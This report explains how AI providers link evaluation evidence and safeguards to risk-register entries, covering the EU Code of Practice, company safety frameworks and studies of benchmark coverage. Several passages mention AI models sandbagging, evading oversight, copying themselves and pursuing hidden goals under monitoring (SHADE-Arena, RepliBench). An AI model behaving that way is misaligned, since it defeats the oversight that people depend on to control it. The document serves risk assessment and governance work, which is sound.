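# Tying Evaluation Evidence and Safeguards to Risk Entries for General-Purpose AI Models

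## What a risk entry records and how evidence is attached to it

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can carry out many kinds of task. For example, the model behind a chat assistant can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry or law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts image generators, robot controllers and predictors of protein structure as general-purpose systems. The organisation that develops such a model and makes it available is its provider.

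The possible harms of a general-purpose AI model are hard to list because users bring their own purposes to it, whereas the maker of an insulin pump can start from what the pump is for and work out what could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (fabricated information, systems that escape human control) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. In safety engineering, a risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk register is an organisation's maintained list of the risks it has identified, and each line in it is a risk entry.

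Published frameworks disagree about which risks a register should include. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) contains a draft register for AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as browsers and databases. Each entry must link an element of the system to a failure and a resulting hazard, as when an agent mishandles its access to files and data and overwhelms a database with repeated queries. The paper advises organisations to keep only risks that academic research or industry cases support. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that a developer leave out a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The first rule produces a short register in which every entry has some support. The second is safer for severe harms that have not yet happened,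 since a lack of cases may mean only that nobody has looked, but it leaves some entries with no evidence at all.

### The fields of an entry

Campos and colleagues, mostly at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, propose six fields for a risk entry. One names the risk owner, the person accountable for managing that risk. They want senior managers in this role, separate from a chief risk officer, who advises and challenges the owners but makes no risk decisions. Without such an officer, they argue, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety.

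Another field records the risk level both before any safeguards (inherent risk) and after accounting for them (residual risk). A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or restricting access. Both levels refer to the provider's riskiest model, so a provider with several models on the market keeps one entry per risk, and a new release can change which model the entry describes. The old evidence may then be attached to a model that nobody tested.

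The level can be a word, a score or a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer numbers because observed outcomes can show them to be wrong. If a provider forecasts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly losses do not change, someone can look for the mistake and find it, whereas a forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Ranges address much of that concern, and Murray and colleagues give each estimate as a most likely value with an interval around it.

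Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers now judge marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But when each release needs only to match the last one, or each company only its rivals, total risk can rise gradually without any single entry showing it. An entry that gives a marginal risk level should therefore name its baseline, because levels measured against different baselines are not comparable.

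The remaining fields hold the indicators by which the provider tracks the risk, the state of the safeguards and indicators of their effect, a mapping between the two sets of indicators, and an action plan with timelines, responsibilities and resources. Ziosi and colleagues would add the scope and assumptions under which the provider identified the risk, the methods it used, and a version history. These additions matter for evidence because without them, someone reading the register a year later cannot tell which model a score belongs to or what the testers assumed.

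### Indicators, safeguards and risk tolerance

Campos and colleagues use two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, usually a model's score on a set of tasks such as Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity exercises. They also recommend watching external signals, such as criminals using language models more often or better software tools being built around a model. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work. Examples are the share of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that succeed in a standard test and the number of jailbroken conversations per month in actual use. For model theft, where continuous measures are scarce, they accept graded security levels.

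Each indicator has a threshold, and the thresholds come in pairs with an if-then form: if the risk indicator reaches this value, then the control indicator must reach that one. What ties a pair together is the risk tolerance, the level of risk that the provider or society has decided not to exceed. Write *k* for the capability that the risk indicator measures, *c* for the strength of the safeguards and *R(k, c)* for the residual risk. *R* rises with *k* and falls with *c*, and the requirement is

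*R(k, c) ≤ T*,

where *T* is the tolerance. Fix any two of the three quantities and the third follows.

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year, a model's help raises each attempt's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and safeguards block this help in a share *c* of attempts. The model then adds 100 × 0.02 × (1 − *c*) successful attacks a year. With a tolerance of 0.1 added attacks a year, *c* must be at least 95%. If the next model adds 4 percentage points, *c* must be at least 97.5%. If the provider's safeguards cannot block the help in more than 90% of attempts, it can stay within the tolerance only if the model adds at most 1 percentage point. A provider that releases the model that adds 4 points with safeguards that block 90% has accepted 0.4 added attacks a year, even if its written tolerance is 0.1.

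Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a score of 60% on Cybench triggers a requirement for a particular security level, to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year. They add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers can often vary only a model's capability, not the strength of its safeguards. Under their rule, a developer that cannot reach the required control threshold puts development on hold.

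The algebra is easy because it assumes that somebody knows *R*. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, and the companies' published documents bear this out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators. None scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, and none justified its pairs of thresholds by showing that residual risk stays within tolerance. Two cautions apply. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the scorers, also at SaferAI, took the criteria from the framework of Campos and colleagues, so a company with a different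 but sound method could score badly. Still, the mapping is the field that connects evidence about the model with evidence about the safeguards, and in public documents it is close to empty. (Legal duties and company frameworks are the subject of the next section.)

### From a risk to a test and a safeguard

Evidence connects to an entry through a chain that runs from the risk to a risk model, an indicator, a test result and then a safeguard. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a harm. In a simple example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group of moderate means attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using an AI model to collect email addresses, produce the malicious program and write convincing messages. Murray and colleagues turn such a risk model into quantities that experts can estimate: how many groups try, how often each tries in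 a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

Each quantity then needs an indicator. Murray and colleagues choose the benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, with the most tasks resembling the step in question. The best current models must still score well below the maximum, because a test that every strong model passes cannot tell them apart. The benchmark should also be accepted by researchers, and specialists are asked to confirm that its tasks are relevant. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the match between tasks and step is often imperfect. The test result is then the score of one particular version of the model. Each safeguard belongs at the step it interrupts, such as a filter on malicious code at the second step of the ransomware story or a limit on bulk messaging at the third.

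Many entries skip the middle steps of the chain and link a capability score directly to a risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The score does not measure who would attack, how well defended the target is or how much damage would follow. Two providers with the same score could face quite different risks if one of them sells only to vetted companies. Turning a score into a probability of harm takes expert judgement, which a later section covers. Even without numbers, the steps are useful because readers can see which ones have neither a test nor a safeguard.

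One benchmark can supply evidence for many risk entries. In the companion study on cyber offence, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the same research group used just two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, for all the factors in its risk models. It generally used Cybench for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors involving breaking into live systems. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the group built nine such models. Reusing the benchmarks was sensible, but a flaw in Cybench would shift the estimates for many steps at once, and nine entries that cite the same score do not provide nine separate pieces of evidence. One entry may also need results from several tests because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a capability that is harmless alone may cause concern in combination with another.

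The same is true of safeguards, perhaps even more so. Because every safeguard has weaknesses, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering them, for example by combining a model trained for safety with input filters, output filters and content monitors. These layers usually apply to every conversation, so the same refusal training may appear under biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and one new jailbreak can quickly weaken the safeguards in all three entries. This matters because Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget for all of a developer's models, which the developer divides among capabilities and their risks. If several residual risks rise together, their total can exceed the budget even if no single entry looks alarming.

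A risk register needs separate records for tests and safeguards that its risk entries refer to. When a test turns out to be faulty or a safeguard fails, the register's keeper can then find every entry that relies on it. The keeper can't do this reliably if descriptions of tests and safeguards are copied as free text from entry to entry.

### An example entry

One risk that merits an entry is that a novice, someone without laboratory training, uses a model's help to make a known biological agent and harms people with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the help works, and the report's experts consider it difficult to judge how far material obstacles still hold novices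 back. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk realised so far. That limit does not apply to the risk a more capable model would add.

The table shows the entry before anyone has attached evidence. Its fields follow Campos and colleagues, with three added rows for scope and assumptions, the risk model, and test results.

| Field | Example entry | What belongs there |
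|---|---|---|
| Risk | A novice makes a known biological agent with a model's help and causes harm | A statement narrow enough to test |
| Scope and assumptions | The provider's most capable public model; a user with ordinary access | Models, users and uses that the entry covers |
| Risk owner | A named senior manager | One person |
| Risk model | Outline only: people who try, attempts by each, chance of success, harm | A value or range for each part, with and without the model |
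| Inherent risk level | *blank* | Level before safeguards, with its baseline |
| Key risk indicator | *blank* | A measurable signal and its threshold |
| Test results | *blank* | Scores or findings, with model version, method and date |
| Safeguards and key control indicator | *blank* | Measures in force, evidence that they work, and a threshold |
| Mapping between indicators | *blank* | The control threshold that each risk threshold triggers |
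| Residual risk level | *blank* | Level after safeguards |
| Action plan | *blank* | Next steps, dates and people |

The residual level depends on everything above it, so a provider that writes "low" there first and looks for support afterwards has recorded an opinion. The safeguard row may be harder to fill than the test row. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on the effectiveness of controls for advanced AI as severely limited, since many controls are recent and some have no sustained record in real use.

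Any result in the test row is a lower bound on what the model can do, because testers with more computing power, more attempts or better tools might have drawn out more. Results also go out of date, because developers replace models quickly and new prompting methods and tools can improve what an unchanged model does. Campos and colleagues therefore want providers to repeat evaluations after set increases in training computation and also at fixed intervals. The fixed intervals are meant to catch improvements that arrive after training has ended.

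## What the EU Code and company frameworks ask for

Several fields of a risk entry correspond to legal duties in the European Union for providers of the most capable models. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks specific to the most advanced models that could have large effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice describing how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the duties in a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the chairs wrote it with about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement in the web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

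Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish their own frameworks. All these texts are evidence of what providers must do or have promised to do, but only test records, incidents and outside reviews can show whether they did it.

### Five kinds of evidence for each risk

Every signatory to the EU Code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Its risk register therefore has at least four entries, and it must also search for other systemic risks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires five elements of analysis for each entry.

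One element is model-independent information, from sources such as past incidents, scientific literature, forecasts and expert interviews. For the earlier example of a novice who makes a biological agent, it could include how often untrained people have tried and where they failed. Another is model evaluation, through question sets, practical tasks, trials with human participants or red teaming. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model or safeguard fail. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Risk modelling then builds on written scenarios of how the harm could happen, and risk estimation gives its probability and severity. The last element is monitoring after release, for instance through user reports, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse.

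The Code's requirements are loosest for the risk estimate. Providers may express it as a score such as "moderate" or in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Two providers could therefore both comply and still produce risk levels that nobody can compare.

A signatory must also define measurable tiers for each of the four risks. A tier is a level of risk defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. For each tier, the provider describes in general terms the safeguards it would need. This pairs risk indicators with control indicators, as in the previous section, but the Code does not require a number for the control indicators.

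The provider then applies a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability that testers missed or that appears later, and for safeguards that attackers get round. In the notation used earlier, the condition becomes

*R(k + m, c − d) ≤ T*,

where *m* is the allowance for extra capability and *d* the allowance for weaker safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical case, a model that added 2 percentage points of success needed safeguards that block 95% of its help. If the provider allows for one more percentage point of added success, the safeguards must block 96.7%. If it also expects them to lose 2 percentage points in real use, they must block 98.7% in tests. Samwald and colleagues list what the margin must cover but give no size for it, and in this example the size decides whether the provider may release the model.

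### How hard to test, and who tests

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's capability. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to minimise the risks that testers bring out too little of that capability and that the model deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging).

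It also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in the scenario and the way people are expected to use the model, including the software and tools around it. For the ransomware group in the previous section, this means giving the model at least the tools and prompts the group could put together, and fine-tuning it if the group could do that. A test with plain prompts and no tools would not meet this requirement, however carefully the testers scored it.

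The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, so a test that meets the standard at release may fall below it a year later as methods improve. Testers get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since refusals can make a capable model look weak, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The provider must describe its elicitation in the Model Report, which it sends before release to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can reveal an obviously broken test but can hardly show that elicitation was thorough, and the AI Office may ask for more.

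In the Model Report, providers must compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place. These roughly correspond to the inherent and residual levels of a risk entry. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against attackers.

Appendix 3.5 requires providers to use independent external evaluators as well as their own testers. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the provider and have expertise in the risk concerned. A provider may go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat their absence as added uncertainty.

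The other exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. For each risk, the provider compares the new model with a reference model. The provider may claim the exemption if it foresees no materially different scenario, if the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and if no known difference in design or safeguards would materially raise the risk. Small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk do not count against the new model.

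This saves effort when a provider releases a smaller version of a model it has already examined. The weak point is the reference model, which can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared and never went through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The entry for a new model can then rest on a comparison with a model for which there is little evidence. Flaws in the testing of either model also affect a benchmark comparison, and if testers failed to bring out the new model's full capabilities, it will look safer than it is.

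### When a provider must test again

The Code has several triggers for new work, and they differ in how much testing they cause.

| Trigger | What the provider must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Points the provider sets, such as a date, an amount of training computation or wider user access (Measure 1.2) | Lighter tests during development and after release | These tests need not meet the Appendix 3 standards |
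| Release on the EU market (Measure 1.2) | Full assessment before release | May reuse earlier work that is still appropriate |
| Reasonable grounds to think that the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker (Measure 7.6) | Full assessment and an updated Model Report | Within a "reasonable" time; before release if the provider itself changed the model |
| Six months, for a provider's most capable models on the market (Measure 7.6) | Updated Model Report based on a full assessment | Not if the model is unchanged, a more capable one will follow within a month, or it is similarly safe for every risk |
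| Twelve months after release, or sooner if doubts arise (Measure 1.3) | Review of whether the framework is adequate and whether staff followed it | Need not include a new test of the model |

Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds that weaken the case: more training, new tools, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses with this model or a similar one. A marked improvement in test methods also counts, so a provider may have to reassess an unchanged model when others develop better tests. This is the rule that deals most directly with stale evidence, meaning evidence whose model version, elicitation, test or safeguards no longer match the current ones.

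Under the recital on proportionality, however, providers need not repeat assessments that are "still appropriate to the systemic risks stemming from the model", and Measure 1.2 applies the same exception to the full assessment. The exception is sensible, since a new interface is no reason to repeat a months-long laboratory trial. But the text sets no limit on how old a result can be, or on how much the model or test methods can change, before the result stops being appropriate. The provider judges this first, and a six-monthly report can consist largely of old results.

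Measure 7.2 partly remedies this by requiring the provider to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would fail. If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an update. For the novice entry, a usable condition might be that a new prompting method raises the model's score on laboratory planning above a stated value. A vaguer condition, such as "a significant change in capability", would be much harder for the AI Office to enforce.

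### The company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has thresholds for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, company experts build a case from evaluations and other evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy names no tests that settle the question. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024 because, it said, predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. Without fixed tests, the decision depends more on judgement, and in February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold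 was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's research threshold depends heavily on judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one, plausibly because of automated research. If more computation and better algorithms together normally improve models by a factor of 9 a year, the doubled rate would improve them by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 a year.

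*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The two Anthropic statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. However,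 the level in a register entry can therefore change without any new test result, and the entry then has to record a forecast and its reasons.

The safeguards that follow a threshold have also become less fixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version promised a pause in development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model past a threshold once it had the required safeguards and had done a follow-up capability assessment. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons types, the company plans to keep filters that screen conversations, access controls and continued red teaming. For automated research, its plans include closer monitoring of its internal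 work and stronger security research. It commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a model past the research threshold and a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

Anthropic has also loosened its testing schedule. Until 2024 it had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a trained model. It then moved to six months, or a fourfold rise in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms), because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Its own review of the first year found that one round of evaluations was three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The 2026 policy schedules reports instead, with a Risk Report every three to six months and an extra analysis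 when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly higher risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines automated tests that have indicative thresholds with deeper investigations, and an internal advisory group weighs the results. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. New work is required for a new frontier model, or when a change in deployment makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. The second condition resembles the "still appropriate" test in the EU Code. In the 2023 version, a doubling of effective computation triggered new work.

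Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses early warning tests with alert thresholds set below each dangerous capability level, so that an alert should come before a model reaches that level between two rounds of testing. This buffer works only if the next round comes on time. The 2024 version aimed for a new round at every sixfold rise in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the 2025 version, once a model reaches a dangerous capability level, the company reviews a written safety case before external release. For levels concerning automated AI research, it also does so before large internal deployments.

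Both companies replace these texts every year or two, so an entry that cites one should give its version.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

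Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and providers that did not sign must show by other means that they comply. It will be hard for outsiders to see how strictly the AI Office applies the rules, because providers give it full Model Reports but the public gets at most summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The chairs argued in 2025 that the Office's safety unit needed 100 staff to do the job well.

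A company's best-known framework may not be the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements that go further than it does, or differ from it, to separate documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used internally. A risk register should therefore name the specific document it cites, not just "the framework".

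### The unspecified link between a test and an entry

None of these documents specifies how a test result supports a risk entry. The EU Code comes closest by requiring scenarios, test results and an estimate for each systemic risk. But a provider can list its results beside the estimate without showing which step of the risk model each result informs, or how a score changes a probability. There is no minimum share of steps that must be supported by a test, and no rule for how much a null result (a test in which the harmful capability did not appear) may lower the estimate.

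Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, structures its misalignment argument more explicitly. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so a reader can look for the tests that support each claim. Anthropic's policy does not require this structure.

The documents also don't provide for evidence shared by several entries. If a benchmark that informs both the cyberattack and loss-of-control entries proves faulty, the provider need not reopen both unless it judges that its case for acceptable risk has been materially weakened. The same holds for a filter that protects against several kinds of misuse. The Code ties the conditions for reassessment to the provider's overall case, so a single result can go out of date without any entry being marked for review.

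## Mapping studies of which risks have tests behind them

A provider cannot attach a test result to a risk entry if nobody has built a relevant test. Several research groups have therefore done coverage analyses, which compare existing tests with lists of risks.

The analyst starts with a list of risks and usually divides each into components. Loss of control, for example, might include a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, its ability to hide from monitors and its tendency to seek power. The analyst then collects tests and decides which components each one measures. Coverage is the share of risks or components that have at least one relevant test.

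Which risks appear to have tests behind them depends on which tests the analyst collects, how closely a test must match a component to count, and whether the study counts benchmarks or questions. A benchmark with 50 difficult hacking tasks is one of 40 benchmarks in one study and 50 of 200,000 questions in another. Even a map with tests for most components shows only that the tests exist. The provider may never have run them, or its model may have done badly on them.

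### Bench-2-CoP

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared popular benchmarks with the EU Code. They took 13 capabilities from the Code, such as offensive cyber skills and evading human oversight, and 9 propensities, or tendencies, such as seeking power or hallucinating (presenting false information as fact). They then read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks the companies use. They kept five that seemed able to test something on the Code's list. To see whether a newer benchmark would do better, they added Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions.

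The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700 of them, and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplies 58,492. The team had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, list the capabilities and propensities that each question tests. To check its labels, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

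*κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

where *p₀* is the share of cases in which two labellers agree and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini reached 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which are good values for a task on which the experts also had disagreements to settle.

Most of the labels fell into a few categories. Gemini assigned 104,640 questions to hallucination, 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. It assigned 31 to offensive cyber skills, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and 5 to autonomy. It assigned none to evading human oversight, to self-replication or self-improvement, or to automated AI research.

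The check against human labels gives little evidence of accuracy on the rare categories. If 31 questions in 194,955 concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 will contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the high agreement comes almost entirely from common categories such as hallucination. If Gemini wrongly marked just one question in 5,000 as offensive cyber, that would produce about 39 false positives, more than the 31 questions it found. The counts of 31 and 17 are therefore best read as "almost none" rather than as exact numbers. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error. This is plausible because, for example, an exam question cannot test whether a model hides its actions from a monitor when the model takes no actions in answering it.

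Coverage as defined above is 77%, since 17 of the 22 capabilities and propensities have at least one question. Autonomy counts as covered with only five questions. The share of questions has a different flaw, because adding a large history exam to the corpus would lower the share for cyberattacks even if the number of cyber questions stayed the same.

### What lies behind the 88% for manipulation

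Prandi and colleagues also added up the questions for each of the Code's four main risks. The Code does not assign capabilities and propensities to particular risks, so the team's experts did.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of corpus | Largest component | Questions on the capability most specific to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
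| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN capabilities: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent: 813 | Evading oversight: 0 |

Harmful manipulation looks thoroughly tested only because the team counted hallucination and bias as components of it, and these make up 94% of its questions. Another 9,502 questions are labelled as testing the processing of images, sound and other media, although most only describe a diagram or similar object in words. Without these three components, 1,455 questions remain, or 0.7% of the corpus, about the same as for cyber offence.

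Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where Gemini's labels count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. A provider can't learn from measuring either one whether its model could change a voter's mind. Trials with human participants, covered in a later section, measure persuasion much more directly.

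The 1,353 questions on lawlessness count towards both cyber offence and CBRN weapons, and they make up most of the cyber total. About three quarters of them come from MMLU, so they mainly test what a model knows rather than how it behaves. The 813 misalignment questions count towards both manipulation and loss of control, and most are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories. A provider that copied these totals into its register would be citing the same exam questions as evidence for several risks.

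The totals are also sums of labels, and one question can have several. A question labelled for both hallucination and bias counts twice towards manipulation, so 88.2% is not strictly a share of questions. Two of the paper's tables also give slightly different counts of questions on lawlessness, 1,353 and 1,395.

The corpus is also probably too large. MMLU's public release has 14,042 test questions, 1,816 development and validation questions, and 99,842 auxiliary training questions. These add up to exactly 115,700, so the corpus very probably includes the training questions, which developers do not use to score models. If so, about half of the 194,955 questions are not part of the evaluations that the study set out to describe. Removing them would not change the zeros, but it would change the totals and percentages considerably.

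The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. The team's list of 23 benchmarks included biosecurity tests from SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the team left them out of the final corpus. It also left out coding benchmarks because it saw little direct relevance to safety, although programming skill matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cybench, which Campos and colleagues use as a risk indicator, is also missing.

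Providers also run their own dangerous-capability tests or commission them from groups such as METR, and often keep the details confidential. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such tests are not part of any standardised system of public accountability, which is a fair point about what outsiders can check. Their study shows that the question sets most often named in public reports cannot support entries on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons or loss of control. It does not show that providers leave these risks untested, because a provider's own register can cite private tests.

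Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, ranks the risks in nearly the opposite order. In this external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not represent the Commission's position, he calls cybersecurity testing "quite mature" and the evaluation of harmful manipulation "in its early stages". His cybersecurity examples include Meta's CyberSecEval, which Bench-2-CoP did not include. CyberSecEval belongs to a family of tests that cover offensive skills and targeted phishing. Vanschoren's ranking is an expert judgement and is not based on a count, but for manipulation it fits the 642 direct questions much better than the 88.2%.

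### Two surveys of safety benchmarks

Most of the tests in Bench-2-CoP were not designed for safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that do aim to measure harm and asked whether each could reveal anything its makers did not already expect.

They found that 170 of the 210 (81%) test known types of failure with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new ways to bring about failures that researchers already understand, for instance by generating and changing prompts automatically. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. A risk can therefore have dozens of benchmarks but little testing against new attacks, which is one reason the EU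 Code requires some open-ended testing.

The review also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or solely on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Such a figure says nothing about how often the situation arises in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

*estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind*.

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test prompts for hateful content and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14% of requests were for hateful content and 5.93% for sexual content. The formula gives about 7 harmful answers per 100,000 requests for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. The refusal rates differ by about 10 percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of 130. (The paper prints a figure of about 120 per 100,000 for sexual content,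 which does not follow from its own inputs.)

This correction suits common harms, but for biological weapons it would give a number close to zero because very few people ask for such help. One successful attack could still be catastrophic, so the estimate has to account for severity separately. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

A survey of benchmarks for AI agents seems to directly contradict Bench-2-CoP, which found no questions on self-replication or evading oversight. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten risks. They rated the coverage of autonomy and control risks as "Moderate-High", with six benchmarks devoted to them. One of these, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers.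 Another, SHADE-Arena, gives agents a hidden harmful goal to pursue while being monitored.

Both findings can be true because the two studies looked at different tests. Li and colleagues left out general language-model benchmarks such as BBQ, while Prandi and colleagues concentrated on tests that large developers commonly report. All six autonomy benchmarks in the agent survey date from 2025 or 2026, so some appeared too late for Bench-2-CoP. The studies also use different units, with Bench-2-CoP counting individual tasks and the agent survey counting whole benchmarks. Adding RepliBench's 86 tasks to the Bench-2-CoP corpus would raise the share for self-replication from zero to 0.04%, whereas in the agent survey RepliBench is one of six benchmarks for its risk.

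The agent survey is more useful for finding a test when filling in a register, but it does not show that any provider has run one.

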